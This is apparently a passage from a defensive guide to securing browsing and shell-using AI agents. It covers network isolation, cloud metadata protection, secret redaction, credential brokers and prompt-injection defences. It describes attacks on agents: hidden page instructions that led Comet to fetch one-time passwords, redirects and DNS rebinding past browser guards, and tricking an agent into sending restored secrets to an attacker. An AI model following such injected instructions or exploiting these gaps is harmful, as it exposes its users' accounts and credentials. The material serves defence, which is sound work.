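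## Limiting network access when the agent drives a browser or a shell

The address check works for a fetch tool because the harness makes the request itself, one URL at a time, whereas a browser makes its own requests. When the glassware assistant opens a supplier's page in its browser, the harness can check the supplier's URL. But the page then loads images, scripts and frames from other addresses, and its scripts can open further connections or send the browser to a different page, all using addresses the model didn't write.

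Many of these requests reveal nothing to an attacker, because the same-origin policy lets a page's script send a request to an internal address but normally stops it from reading the reply. Navigation is more dangerous because the harness passes any page the browser displays to the model, including internal ones. A request can also do harm when nobody reads the reply, as the blind requests to TicketOracle did.

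The check runs only on requests made through the fetch tool, and a model with a shell can make requests without that tool. It can use curl, a standard command-line program, or a few lines of Python. It can also install a package whose installer contacts a server.

### What OpenClaw's browser guard missed

OpenClaw has a guard that checks where its browser may go, and in April 2026 its maintainers published several advisories about gaps in it. *GHSA-vr5g-mmx7-h897* (2026), in GitLab's advisory database, describes how OpenClaw checked a URL when the model asked to open it, but a click could take the browser to another URL without the same check. For example, a button marked "show prices" could run a script that opens an administration page on the agent's own network. The model would only have asked for a click, so the guard would have had no internal address to refuse.

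Version 2026.4.8 fixed that flaw, but two releases later the maintainers had to extend the guard to key presses and form submissions, according to Corgea's *OpenClaw*, a security company's copy of the advisory. The same release added the guard to browser sessions that were already open when the agent attached to them, according to another Corgea entry. OSV's *GHSA-53vx-pmqw-863c* (2026) reports that the default settings allowed navigation to private networks. In July, it emerged that some actions, including clicks, could still trigger navigation after the check, and that a script the model ran next could read the internal page (GitLab's *CVE-2026-53812* (2026)). Version 2026.5.18 fixed this.

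The guard was also open to DNS rebinding, according to an advisory that GitLab's *GHSA-xq94-r468-qwgj* (2026) dates to 17 April. Pinning fixes this in a fetch tool but is much harder in a browser, which looks up names for every host that a page mentions. According to Corgea, the maintainers instead made the restrictive policy refuse any hostname not on an allow-list. That works for an agent with a few known sites, but the glassware assistant finds its suppliers through a search engine, so it can't list them in advance.

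### Pages that take over the browser

These gaps all assume that the browser itself works as designed. A hostile page can also exploit a flaw in the browser and run the attacker's own code on the machine. Li and Wang (2026), in *AI Web Crawler Security White Paper*, tested this on several AI products that run browsers on their servers. The researchers, from Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, found that multiple products allowed it. The affected products together serve more than a billion people. The paper describes four attacks without naming the products:

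| Feature under attack | How the hostile page got in | Browser | Sandbox | What the researchers reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI search with an allow-list of sites | A search site on the list redirected to it | Chrome 120 | Off | Control of the server |
| Screenshot service for the product's own domain | Another feature copied the hostile code into a shareable page on that domain | An older version | On | Cloud metadata |
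| Page reader that removed script tags | The code was in an image's error handler instead | Chrome 121 | Not stated | Control of the server |
| Hidden crawler behind an AI search product | The visible search refused the URL, but the crawler had fetched it three days later | Chrome 122 | Off | Control of the server |

The attacks relied on flaws already public. Chrome 120 to 122 date from the winter of 2023–24, and Li and Wang used version 143 for their own performance tests. They do not date the attacks, so the browsers may have been less outdated at the time than that comparison suggests. They also don't give the number of products tested, so the study shows that such attacks are practical, but not how common the weakness is.

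Chrome's sandbox confines the process that handles a page, so code that takes over the process still can't open files or start programs. On servers, developers often run Chrome inside a container, a package that isolates a program from the rest of the machine. Chrome may fail to start there because its sandbox needs permissions that the container lacks, so many teams switch the sandbox off. Li and Wang recommend correcting the container's settings instead, either with a profile that permits only the system calls Chrome needs or by granting a broad administrative permission called SYS_ADMIN. The profile is safer because SYS_ADMIN makes it easier to break out of the container.

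Removing unused features also helps. By Li and Wang's count, about 16% of Chrome's high-severity flaws from 2023 to 2025 involved 3D graphics and the graphics processor, and about 23% involved the compiler that speeds up JavaScript. An agent that reads price lists rarely needs 3D graphics. Turning off the compiler slows pages down, so a builder should test this on real sites first.

In the screenshot attack, the sandbox blocked access to files, but the researchers still reached the metadata service. A limit on network access therefore has to work even when an attacker controls the browser.

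### Four places to enforce the limit

The options below run from weakest to strongest.

| Where the limit sits | What it covers | Blind spots | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request interception in the browser | Requests that the automation software can intercept | Redirects, some background traffic, a browser under the attacker's control | Very little |
| Outbound proxy | Web traffic that programs send to it | Programs that ignore the proxy, unless a firewall forces them through it | One more service to run |
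| Firewall rules or a network namespace | Every connection from an account or container | Differences between public websites; a break-out through the operating system | Administration and regular tests |
| Separate machine with no route inside | Everything on the machine, even after a break-out | Whatever the machine holds or can still reach | Rent and some delay |

With **request interception**, the harness has the browser pause each request so that code can approve or refuse it. This is quick to add, and the harness can tell the model why a page failed to load. OpenClaw's *Browser control risks* lists what can escape OpenClaw's interception: redirects, the first request of a popup window, page code that runs after the guard's time window closes, some background requests, and service worker traffic. A service worker is a script that a site installs in the browser to handle its pages' requests.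 Playwright's *Service Workers* shows that when a service worker handles a request, an interception rule can act only on the worker's copy of it. According to OpenClaw, complete prevention needs network isolation or a proxy that enforces the policy.

Playwright, a widely used library for controlling browsers, offers agents an MCP server with an allow-list and a block-list of origins. Playwright's *Configuration* describes these lists as a convenience, "not a security boundary", because they do not affect redirects. Playwright's *Networking and Security* advises against using the library on untrusted web content, since a page can escape the browser and run code on the machine. An agent that browses the web can hardly avoid untrusted content, so it needs isolation imposed from outside Playwright.

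The browser sends its requests to an **outbound proxy**, which runs the address check and makes the connection itself. This stops DNS rebinding and covers redirects and clicks, because each leads to a new request through the proxy. For an HTTPS page, the browser asks the proxy to open an encrypted tunnel to a hostname. The proxy can refuse the address, but it can't read the path or the content unless the firm installs software to decrypt the traffic.

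OpenClaw can send its own traffic through a proxy that the user supplies. If the user turns this on without a valid proxy address, the protected commands won't start, which is safer than connecting directly. But according to the OpenClaw documentation, raw network connections, native add-ons and other programs that the agent starts may bypass the proxy. A shell command can connect directly despite the proxy setting. To force traffic through the proxy, a builder has to use a firewall to block all other outbound connections.

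Many programs accept a list of hosts to contact without the proxy. OpenClaw clears this list because an entry for the local machine would let the most dangerous requests skip the check. Playwright's sample configuration exempts localhost and a set of internal domains, so a builder who copies it exempts what the proxy should block. Even with a proxy configured, Chromium by default contacts loopback and link-local addresses directly, including the metadata address.

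A firewall in the operating system applies to the browser, the shell and anything they start. *Limit access to the Instance Metadata Service*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), gives a Linux rule that lets only one named user account reach the metadata address. AWS suggests that such allow rules are easier to manage than rules against particular programs, because someone has to decide which software needs access. The agent must run under a different account, without administrator rights that would let it remove the rule. The sample rule covers only the IPv4 address, so a machine with the IPv6 metadata address needs a second rule. Linux drops these rules when it restarts unless the administrator makes them persistent.

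A network namespace gives a group of processes its own network connections, routes and firewall rules. If the only route out of the browser's namespace leads to the proxy, the browser can't connect to anything else, whatever its settings are. Containers normally have their own namespace, but the host networking option makes them share the machine's. AWS states that administrators of its container service can't block the metadata service in that mode.

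Processes in different namespaces still share one operating system, so an attacker who breaks out of a container may reach everything on the machine. The attacker gains little if the browser runs on a separate machine that has no passwords on it and no route to the firm's network. Li and Wang also advise giving each task a fresh browser and destroying it afterwards, so that a hostile page can't affect the next task.

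A cloud provider's firewall can block the route to the internal network. Li and Wang list cloud firewalls as one way to isolate a browser, and advise testing that the metadata service is then unreachable. That test would fail on AWS. The security consultancy Latacora tested containers there and reports in *ECS on EC2* (2025) that neither of Amazon's two network filters can block the metadata service, because Amazon provides it through the software underneath the virtual machine. A builder has to restrict the service on the machine itself or switch it off.

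### Protecting the metadata service itself

In 2019 an intruder stole data on about 106 million people from Capital One, an American bank. The intruder sent requests through a misconfigured web application firewall, which filters traffic to a website, and obtained temporary credentials from the metadata service. Those credentials gave access to the bank's files in Amazon's cloud storage. At the time, any program that could send the service a plain GET request, the kind a browser sends to open a page, could read the metadata.

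Later that year Amazon introduced a second version of the service, IMDSv2. AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* doesn't name Capital One, but misconfigured web application firewalls come first among the four weaknesses it addresses. The new version requires two steps, which AWS's *How Instance Metadata Service Version 2 works* sets out:

1. The program sends a PUT request, with a header that states how long the session should last, from one second to six hours. The service returns a token. It refuses the request if it carries an X-Forwarded-For header, which proxies often add when they pass on someone else's request.
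2. The program sends an ordinary GET request for the metadata, with the token in another header. If the machine requires IMDSv2, a request without a valid token gets an error.

Google's and Microsoft's metadata services require less than Amazon's. A request to Google's must include the header "Metadata-Flavor: Google", which shows that the sender intended to request metadata (Google Cloud's *View and query VM metadata*). A request to Microsoft's must include "Metadata: true", and the service, like Amazon's, rejects requests that contain an X-Forwarded-For header (Microsoft's *Azure Instance Metadata Service*).

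How much this helps depends on what the agent's tool can send. The table covers the case where the request can reach the service and no other restriction applies.

| Can the agent read the metadata? | Plain GET only | GET with headers of the model's choice | Any method and headers, or a shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, old version | yes | yes | yes |
| Amazon, IMDSv2 required | no | no | yes |
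| Google | no | yes | yes |
| Microsoft | no | yes | yes |

A simple fetch tool sends only plain GET requests, which all three current metadata services reject. A shell can send any request, and Amazon's guide shows how to get a token and use it with two shell commands. A browser that opens the metadata address as a page sends a plain GET, which fails, but some harnesses let the model run scripts in the page. A script on a page from the metadata address has the same origin as the service, so the browser would let it send the PUT request and the headers. DNS rebinding could let a hostile page's own script do the same.

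IMDSv2 also has a hop limit. Every IP packet carries a counter that each router lowers by one, and a router discards the packet when the counter reaches zero. Amazon can start the counter at one for packets that carry the token, so they don't leave the machine. Amazon designed this for machines misconfigured as routers, but it can also keep the token from a container if the container's network adds a hop.

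Latacora tested this on Amazon's container service with the limit at one. A container on the default "bridge" network couldn't get the metadata, but containers using host networking or "awsvpc" mode could. Amazon recommends awsvpc mode, which gives each container its own network card. A separate setting blocks access in that mode, but Latacora found no effective way to block it with host networking while the container kept its own cloud permissions.

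The hop limit is often two. AWS's *Configure instance metadata options for new instances* recommends two for machines that run containers, and AWS's *IMDSv2* gives two as the default for Amazon Linux 2023. Amazon chose that value so that programs in containers can get credentials, but a builder wants to prevent this when the container has a browser or shell.

Microsoft's newer Metadata Security Protocol can restrict a shell too. A small helper program on the machine intercepts each request to the metadata service, identifies the program that sent it, and signs the request if that program is on an allow-list. The service rejects unsigned requests, so a program can't get metadata by bypassing the helper. The default settings still let every user on the machine read the metadata, so a builder has to write the allow-list to restrict access. Microsoft supports the feature on Windows, Ubuntu and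 its own Linux distribution but not, for example, on Red Hat 9.

### A configuration for the glassware assistant

Suppose the firm's machine is on AWS, and the firm also wants to give the assistant a shell for turning suppliers' spreadsheets into tables. This setup fits:

1. Rent a second, smaller machine for the browser and the shell, with no route to the firm's network. Keep the harness, the search key and the mailbox token on the first machine. Let the first machine open connections to the second, but not the other way round.
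2. Give the second machine no cloud identity and turn its metadata service off. On the first machine, require IMDSv2, set the hop limit to one, and let only the account that needs credentials reach the service.
3. Run the browser in a container whose only way out is a proxy, and run that proxy outside the container under another account. The proxy refuses every range in the previous section's table. Send the fetch tool's requests through it as well, so that one list covers both tools.
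4. Give the shell's container no network. The harness can copy the spreadsheets in and the tables out.
5. Keep Chrome's sandbox on and install its updates promptly. Turn off Chromium's direct route to local addresses, block service workers, and start a new browser container for each task.

A firm that doesn't want to pay for a second machine can run both containers on the first. The network limits are then nearly the same, but an attacker who breaks out of a container will be on the same machine as the mailbox token.

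The firm should then test the setup from inside the browser's container by trying to reach a public page, the metadata service's IPv4 and IPv6 addresses, and the first machine. Only the public page should load. A failed connection can also mean that nothing was listening at the address, so OpenClaw's proxy test starts a temporary local server and confirms that the proxy won't connect to it. The firm can do the same with a temporary server on the first machine, then build a public test page that leads to that server through a redirect, a frame and a button. It should repeat the tests after every restart and browser update.

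## Keeping secrets away from the model and its logs

The network limits keep the glassware assistant away from credentials it was not meant to have, but the firm deliberately gave it two secrets, the search key and the mailbox token. The harness keeps both on the first machine, but they can reach the model if a developer puts them in a prompt or a tool prints them. Each step resends the whole text, so a secret that enters the text once goes to the model's provider many times, and usually into the harness's logs as well.

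### How a secret gets into the text

Developers often keep keys in environment variables, which are named values that a program receives when it starts. By default, the program passes them to every program it starts. Kim and colleagues note that many agent frameworks tell developers to store API keys there unencrypted. An agent with a shell can print every environment variable with one command. In one of the attacks in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), the agent did this when asked, and the output included the secret.

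Many leaks of secrets come from ordinary debugging messages. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sampled 17,022 skills, which are packages of instructions and code that give an agent a new ability. They ran the suspicious ones in a sandbox with fake credentials and confirmed leaks in 520, of which 437 came from carelessness rather than malice. Of the 1,371 flaws in the careless skills, 1,007 were secrets that the code printed or logged. Programmers print values while testing and forget to remove the line. This does little harm on a person's screen, but a harness gives the model whatever a program prints. More important for browsing agents, 237 skills behaved normally until the content they processed, such as a web page, contained a hostile instruction.

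Command lines can hold secrets too. In *SlotGuard*, Xia and Park (2026) describe an audit of agent logs that found a key for Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service. The agent had run a standard command that lists running programs with the full command that started each one. Someone had written the key into the command that started an experiment, as a fallback in case the environment variable was empty.

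Secrets can also leak from files. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a paper on healthcare agents, reports an audit that found keys in shell start-up files, in project settings and in configuration files that every user of the machine could read. Error messages can also repeat a secret, for instance when a failed connection prints a database's full address, including the password. Docker's *Manage credentials* warns that the error output of password tools may contain sensitive information, and Docker's own tool hides that output by default.

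The pages an agent opens can also expose secrets. In a logged-in session, a settings page may display an API key and the mailbox may contain a one-time code. Hall and Sen (2026), in *Security advisory for AI-assisted browsing interactions with the 1Password browser extension*, describe a worse case, in which the password manager's extension is unlocked and a misled assistant may be able to open the manager's website, sign in automatically and view the stored items. Public pages can contain other people's secrets. Gorijala (2026), in *Secrets That Survive Everything*, examined about 2,000 web applications at one organisation and found that 113 sent live credentials to visitors, mostly inside scripts. A fetch tool that returns only a page's visible text would drop most of these, but one that returns the source would pass them to the model.

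### Hiding a secret from the log, the provider or the model

Redaction means finding secrets in text and removing or replacing them before passing the text on. People use it to keep secrets out of logs and off the screen, from the company that runs the model, or from the model itself. A harness can achieve one of these goals and fail at the others.

Filtering secrets out of the log protects them from anyone who later opens it. The model still receives the real values, though, so a hidden instruction can make it repeat them elsewhere. To keep a secret from the model's provider, the harness has to replace it before the text leaves the firm's machine. This also helps a firm that runs its own model, because a hidden instruction can't make the model reveal a value it never received.

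If a firm uses a hosted model, it can hide a key from both the model and its provider by replacing the key with a placeholder before the text leaves the firm's machine. The log needs separate care, because the key will still end up there if the harness restores the real value to run a tool call and then logs the completed call.

### Finding secrets in text

The oldest way to detect secrets is to search for known formats. Many services issue keys with a fixed prefix and length, which a short pattern can match. A key for SendGrid, an email-sending service, starts with "SG.", followed by a group of 22 characters and a group of 43. Detectors also search for names such as "token=" or "password:" and treat what follows as a secret. This catches passwords, which have no fixed format, but misses secrets with an unexpected name or no name.

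A detector can also look for secrets by measuring how random a string is, without relying on its format or name. The usual measure is Shannon entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of the string that each character makes up. A higher value means a more even mixture of characters. The password "Summer2026" scores 2.9 bits per character, while a file checksum of 64 hexadecimal digits typically scores about 3.8. A detector with a threshold of 3.5 would therefore miss the password and report the checksum, which is not a secret.

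Suppose a tool returns three quoted strings to the assistant:

| Quoted string | Detector | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A SendGrid key that ends in a letter | SendGrid format | Catch |
| A SendGrid key that ends in a hyphen | SendGrid format | Miss |
| The checksum of a supplier's catalogue | Randomness above 3.5 bits | False alarm |

*Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (Mishra, 2026) describes this miss in a real scanner that Mishra wrote. The scanner's pattern for SendGrid keys had to end at a word boundary, a place where a letter, digit or underscore meets some other character. A letter followed by a closing quotation mark forms a boundary, but a hyphen followed by one does not, so the pattern failed on quoted keys that ended in a hyphen. The hyphen is one of the 64 characters used in SendGrid keys, so the scanner missed one key in 64. The scanner had a randomness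 rule as a fallback, but that rule ignored strings that contained a dot, as every SendGrid key does.

Mishra generated keys from each rule's own pattern and put them into twelve kinds of surrounding text. Five of the 24 rules failed on some or all keys that ended in a hyphen. Gitleaks, a widely used scanner, accepts only certain characters after a key, and this fault affected six of the nine key types it detected. Mishra's scanner also reported ten secrets in 292,527 lines of real open-source code, and all ten were false alarms. In an agent, a false alarm gives the model a blank where it needed a checksum or an order number.

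Gorijala's results on web pages were also poor. Of 194 credentials in the organisation's scripts, the best scanner that works on code alone found 36.6%, and the best designed for running applications found 77.8%. All nine scanners missed the same 27 credentials. Gorijala acknowledges a developer's conflict of interest. All the data came from one organisation that relies heavily on Microsoft's cloud, so the percentages may not apply to other sites.

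A small language model can take context into account where a pattern can't. In *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models*, Rahman, Wahab and colleagues (2025) used patterns to find candidate secrets and a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters to classify which were real. It reached 0.985 out of 1 on F1, a score that accounts for both missed secrets and false alarms. Because the model checks only the candidates, it can remove false alarms but can't recover a key that the patterns missed.

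### Blanks, labels and realistic substitutes

When the harness finds a secret, it has to replace it with something. Suppose a settings file contains a database address that includes the username and password. A **blank** hides the password, but the model may treat the password as missing and request one. A **typed label** such as DB_PASSWORD shows what was there, but it also reveals the type of secret and may make the address invalid. A **realistic substitute**, an invented password of the same length and kind, leaves an address that still looks usable. The harness keeps a table of substitutes and real values so that it can put the real ones back.

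*SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) compares labels with substitutes for personal data in chat questions. The system replaces a real value, such as a name, with an invented one and restores the original in the answer. It keeps two copies of the conversation, one with real values for the user and one with substitutes for the provider, because otherwise it would resend the real values in old messages at every turn. In a test on 1,124 artificial questions, the versions with substitutes scored 94.9% for similarity in meaning to the originals, against 81.6% with labels. These scores don't measure whether the model's answers improved.

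Jathanna then asked another model to guess the hidden values. It recovered three of 196 from the labelled questions and none from those with substitutes, a difference that could be due to chance. Restoring the originals is also difficult when the answer uses only part of an invented name. If it shortens "Ashley Wise" to "Ashley", the program has to search for the partial name, and a careless search would also alter "Ashley County".

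### SlotGuard

Xia and Park designed SlotGuard for agents, whose tools return file paths, commands and settings rather than chat. They assume that the provider runs the model correctly but may keep the text, and that the local machine, its tools and its files can be trusted. SlotGuard covers both secrets and "structural bindings", their term for paths, hostnames, email addresses and other details that identify a person or firm without granting access.

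SlotGuard replaces the private parts of a file path with labels and keeps the useful ending, so the model can still tell that a file is a PDF in a folder named "legal". It replaces each secret with a realistic substitute and uses the same substitute every time that secret appears. A record of the session, called a semantic entity graph, links each protected value to fragments and altered forms of it that appear later. When the model requests a tool call, SlotGuard restores the real values on the local machine.

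For the leakage tests, the researchers generated 30 sessions with 9,229 file paths, and another 200 sessions with 852 planted credentials. Some credentials appeared whole, while others sat inside longer strings, appeared in pieces or came back in a later step. SlotGuard removed all the marked private characters from the paths. The results for credentials were:

| Method | Credentials leaked | Sessions with a leak |
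|---|---|---|
| No protection | 100% | 100% |
| Typed labels | 23.5% | 100% |
| Realistic substitutes alone | 23.5% | 100% |
| SlotGuard with the session record | 0% | 0% |

Labels and substitutes both leaked 200 of 852 credentials (23.5%), and all 200 were credentials that appeared in pieces. A workload with fewer split credentials would have had a lower leak rate. The session record eliminated the leaks, while the substitutes kept the agent working.

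To measure that, Xia and Park gave four models 200 tasks under each kind of protection. "Generic redaction" here means replacing a value with an uninformative placeholder.

| Tasks completed | Unprotected | Generic redaction | Typed labels | SlotGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 2.5% | 38.5% | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 2.5% | 20.5% | 98.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 2.5% | 21.5% | 100% |
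| Llama-3.3-70B | 93.5% | 2.5% | 31.5% | 93.5% |

The last column is for the whole system, including its treatment of paths, so the substitutes alone don't explain the gain. A separate test with a small model on 12 tasks gives a rough idea of how much each part contributes. The full system completed ten tasks, and removing either the realistic substitutes or the preserved path endings reduced that to six. The researchers also built 160 tasks from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of office work. SlotGuard scored between 87.5% and 95%, typed labels between 26.9% and 36.9%, and generic redaction zero, but these tasks required only the right file, not finished work.

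The zero leak rate holds for secrets the researchers planted themselves, in forms they knew about. They didn't test real sessions from a working company, or an attacker who tries to reconstruct values from the surrounding text. The session record follows keywords and patterns, so a paraphrase can escape it, and whatever the detector misses stays visible. SlotGuard let through one of 24 difficult inputs, the path of the administrator's private login key. All the workloads came from software projects and office files, so it is unknown how well the method works on web pages.

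SlotGuard also doesn't stop an injected instruction from sending data out, as Xia and Park acknowledge. If a harness restores substitutes in every tool call, a hidden instruction can make the agent send a substitute to the attacker's server, and the harness will swap in the real key on the way. The harness therefore has to check that the destination is allowed to receive a secret before restoring it.

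### Credential brokers

A credential broker is a component outside the model that adds the real secret to an approved request. In the simplest case, the harness itself adds the search key when it builds the glassware assistant's search request.

A separate broker becomes useful when programs in a sandbox have to make authenticated requests of their own. Suppose the assistant writes a script that looks up 200 products through the paid search service. The shell's container had no network until now, so the firm gives it a single route, which leads to the broker. One request then goes like this:

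1. An employee stores the search key with the broker and writes a rule for it. fnox's *Credential proxy* shows what a strict rule can contain: one host, certain methods such as GET, certain paths, and the header that will carry the key.
2. The harness starts the script with a placeholder in place of the key. Some software checks that a key has the right format, so fnox lets the user choose a placeholder that passes.
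3. The script sends its request with the placeholder in the header.
4. The broker decrypts the request, which it can do because the container trusts the broker's certificate. It compares the host, method and path with the rule and refuses anything that doesn't match.
5. The broker puts the real key in the header, checks the service's address as a fetch tool would, and opens its own encrypted connection to the service.
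6. The reply comes back through the broker, which should remove the key if an error message repeats it. If the reply is a redirect, the new address has to pass the rule before the key goes there. The log should record the rule and the destination, but not the header.

Docker's sandboxes for coding agents work similarly. The sandbox holds only a marker, and a proxy on the host machine matches the destination and overwrites the header. Builders should check for exceptions. One option passes real login tokens into the sandbox, and a third-party agent that logs in inside the sandbox may store the real token there.

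Docker also has an experimental type of secret for which the proxy replaces a placeholder with the real key anywhere in a request to a listed host. This helps with services that expect the key in the request body. But if the host lets users publish text, a misled agent could write the placeholder in a public comment, and the proxy would replace it with the key. Restricting the replacement to one named header avoids this.

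The key used to call the model can go behind a proxy too. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes agents that send their model traffic through a separate container, which holds the key. GitHub points out that removing every secret from an agent makes it somewhat less useful, because coding work needs broad access to tools and files.

Programs that need no secrets should get a filtered environment. The harness passes them a short allow-list of variables, such as the language setting, instead of its whole environment. On Linux, a program can normally read the environment of other programs under the same account, so the harness has to run under a different account or outside the container. Filtering variables also doesn't protect keys stored in files.

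### Signing in without showing the password

Websites take passwords through forms, where the model could read them. A password manager can fill in the form while the model isn't reading the page. The password manager 1Password launched an integration with Claude in July 2026, according to MacRumors (2026). 1Password explains that Claude requests a login and gives a reason, and the user approves the request in the 1Password app, picks another login or refuses. The 1Password extension then fills in the form, but only on a page that matches the website saved with the login. Claude stops reading the page until the extension has submitted the form. If the submission fails, the extension clears the fields before Claude starts reading again.

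Claude receives the name of the login, the username and the saved web addresses, but not the password or the one-time code. While Claude controls a tab, the extension also removes its own buttons from the page so Claude can't use them to reach other logins. This addresses part of the risk described in the January advisory. According to the user guide, the integration needs a Mac, doesn't support passkeys and doesn't reliably handle "sign in with Google" buttons.

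agent-browser, a command-line tool that lets agents control a browser, has a similar vault without the approval by default. According to agent-browser's *Security*, the user saves a login under a name, and the model asks for a login by that name. The tool normally opens the saved address itself. If the model wants to sign in on a page that is already open, the tool compares the page's origin with the saved one and checks again before it fills each field. This stops a copy of a login page on another domain from collecting the password.

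The vault encrypts its files, but if the user doesn't supply a key, the vault generates one and stores it in the same folder as the files, in the user's home directory. File permissions prevent other accounts from reading them, but an agent whose shell runs under the user's account could read both the key and the files. The browser tool and the shell therefore need separate accounts or containers.

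Logging in also creates a secret, the session cookie. The agent-browser tool has a command that saves the browser's state to a file, which would let an agent copy the session. A builder can forbid that command in the tool's policy file.

### A test of one vault

In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), who work for Corvic, tested their company's own broker, Corvic Security Vault. On 27 September 2026 they ran two experiments from inside the sandbox where the agent's code runs. Each experiment had access to one outside service.

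All 16 security probes gave the result the team had specified in advance. A request to GitHub succeeded although the code had no credential. The team then looked for the credential in the 20 environment variables, in 12 usual file locations and in the request the code had prepared, and did not find it. It also did not appear in the responses from three websites that repeat back whatever they receive, and OpenAI's service reported that a request to it had no credentials. Both cloud metadata addresses timed out.

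The other connection did not work because the vault put the key in a header, but FRED, an economic database, takes it in the URL. No secret leaked, and the team counted the failure separately from the security probes.

In the probes, the vault kept a credential out of the obvious places during one run. This doesn't establish how well it resists attack, because the team ran fixed code and didn't have a model follow hostile instructions. Kenney and colleagues also didn't test redirects, DNS rebinding, browser tools or a destination under an attacker's control. Redirects and rebinding are the most important omissions, because they defeated several of the address checks in agent frameworks, and a broker that follows a redirect carelessly would send the key to the new destination.

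### Access without the secret

A misled agent can still use whatever the broker lets it use. Kenney and colleagues scored eight threats by likelihood and harm, with 25 as the maximum. By their estimate, the vault cut the score for a secret pasted into a prompt from 25 to 4. For a connection with more permissions than it needs, the score fell only from 20 to 15, because a token that can delete files can still do so when a broker attaches it to a request. 1Password acknowledges the same limit. After sign-in, the agent acts within the user's session, and the password manager can't control what it does there.

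For the glassware assistant, the mailbox token matters most. A broker keeps the token out of logs and pages, but an injected instruction could still make the assistant forward last month's mail. If the mail service uses separate URLs for creating drafts and sending them, the broker can limit this risk by attaching the token to requests that create a draft and refusing those that send one, leaving the user to send the mail.

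## Detecting and resisting instructions hidden in web pages

Other guards are meant to stop the glassware assistant from following a hostile page's instructions in the first place. The harness can delete suspicious text before the model reads it, label page text as untrusted, or block pages that look hostile. The model's developer can also train it to ignore instructions in pages. Deleting hidden text and searching for known phrases are deterministic. Classifiers and trained resistance are probabilistic, so they sometimes fail even when nothing is broken.

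### Removing text that people can't see

The security team at Brave, a browser company, hid instructions for Perplexity's Comet in HTML comments and in white text on a white background. According to *Building Browser Agents* (2025), if a user just asked for a summary of the page, Comet would follow instructions to fetch a one-time password from the user's email or open a banking site.

A cleaning step can delete hidden text from a web page. Comments and hidden form fields are easy to find in the HTML. White-on-white text is harder to find because the harness has to render the page and compare each element's colour, size and position with its surroundings. An attacker can also put Unicode characters that take up no space on the screen between the letters of a suspicious word, so that a filter no longer recognises it. The harness can delete these characters too, but deleting all of them would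 damage ordinary text in Persian and several Indian scripts, which need some of them.

The page should be cleaned before the harness converts it to plain text, because the conversion strips the tags and styles that show which passages are hidden.

The main drawback is lost content. Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues (2025) point out in *BrowseSafe* that ordinary sites hide text for screen readers and put security tokens in hidden form fields. The glassware assistant also needs delivery charges, which a supplier might put in a section that stays hidden until the visitor clicks.

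An attacker can defeat cleaning by writing in plain view, for example in a product review. How common this is varies by sample. Most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found were invisible, but in *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 38,675 attacked pages from Perplexity, about 86% were in ordinary paragraphs, users' posts, shared documents and messages. The collection underrepresents hidden text because the team required each injection to appear in every version of the page, including a screenshot, and moved those that did not.

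### Searching for familiar phrases

A harness can search the cleaned text for phrases common in injections, just as it searches for the formats of known keys. This takes almost no time. Perplexity's browser agent uses 25 such patterns alongside a classifier, according to Chen and colleagues.

Attackers can evade a pattern by rewording, translating or encoding an instruction. About 96% of the injections in BrowseSafe++ used explicit commands, but Perplexity found most of the injections with its classifier and patterns, so subtler ones may be missing. Patterns also go out of date. In the first nine months of 2026, Perplexity recorded 133 combinations of attack type, position and goal that it hadn't seen before, in addition to the 481 it recorded in the last four months of 2025.

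Patterns also match harmless pages, such as news articles that quote an injection. More than half of the matches in Khodayari and colleagues' search were not injections. A match is therefore a better reason to examine a page than to block it.

### Marking the page as untrusted

Some harnesses have not shown the model where a web page begins. Mudryi and colleagues found that Browser Use put the page's HTML at the end of the prompt, with no boundary around it and no warning about instructions inside. That position increased the risk because models tend to give extra weight to the beginning and end of their input. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes four injection techniques that extracted private information from a user's Gmail account, and attributes the flaws to treating outside content as trusted.

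Spotlighting means marking untrusted text and telling the model to treat it as data. Guidance from Chrome for Developers (2026) describes two ways to do it:

- Delimiting puts tags or unusual characters around the page text. It adds very few tokens, but an attacker who guesses the closing tag can write it into the page and make the following text appear to come from outside the page. A new random tag for each request makes guessing impractical.
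- Base64 encoding rewrites the page in an alphabet of 64 characters, so the attacker's text can't contain a working tag. Every three bytes become four characters, which makes the text about 33% longer. The increase in tokens is probably larger, because common words often take one token each while encoded text breaks into short fragments. The model also has to decode the page correctly to use it.

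Chrome's guidance recommends putting delimiters around untrusted text when the risk is low and encoding it in Base64 when the risk is high. But Base64 only stops an attacker from forging the boundary. The model still decodes the text to answer the user's question, so a persuasive instruction in that text can still influence it without a forged tag.

Prompt sandwiching is a related method in which the harness repeats the user's request after the page. This counters an injection that tells the model to forget its task, but not one that presents the attacker's request as a necessary step in that task.

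### Classifiers trained on hostile pages

A classifier gives each page a score, and the harness treats pages that score above a threshold as hostile. The classifier's recall is the share of hostile pages it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless pages it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both.

The table compares three classifiers. The recall of BrowseSafe-Guard and the false-alarm rate of BrowseSafe follow from other scores that their developers published.

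| | Prompt Guard 2 | BrowseSafe | BrowseSafe-Guard, text version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer and date | Meta, April 2025 | Perplexity, November 2025 | Perplexity, October 2026 |
| Size | 86 million parameters | 30 billion, with 3 billion active at a time | 0.8 billion |
| Training data | Known attacks, ordinary prompts and web text | 11,039 artificial pages based on real ones | 29,500 pairs of pages, mostly with real injections |
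| Recall | 97.5% on Meta's test, 22.1% on BrowseSafe's | 84.1% | 98% on HTML, 94% on Markdown |
| False alarms | 1% on Meta's test | About 1.7% | 1.35% on HTML, 7.4% on Markdown |
| Speed or cost | 92 milliseconds per 512 tokens | Under a second per page | $0.18 per 1,000 pages |

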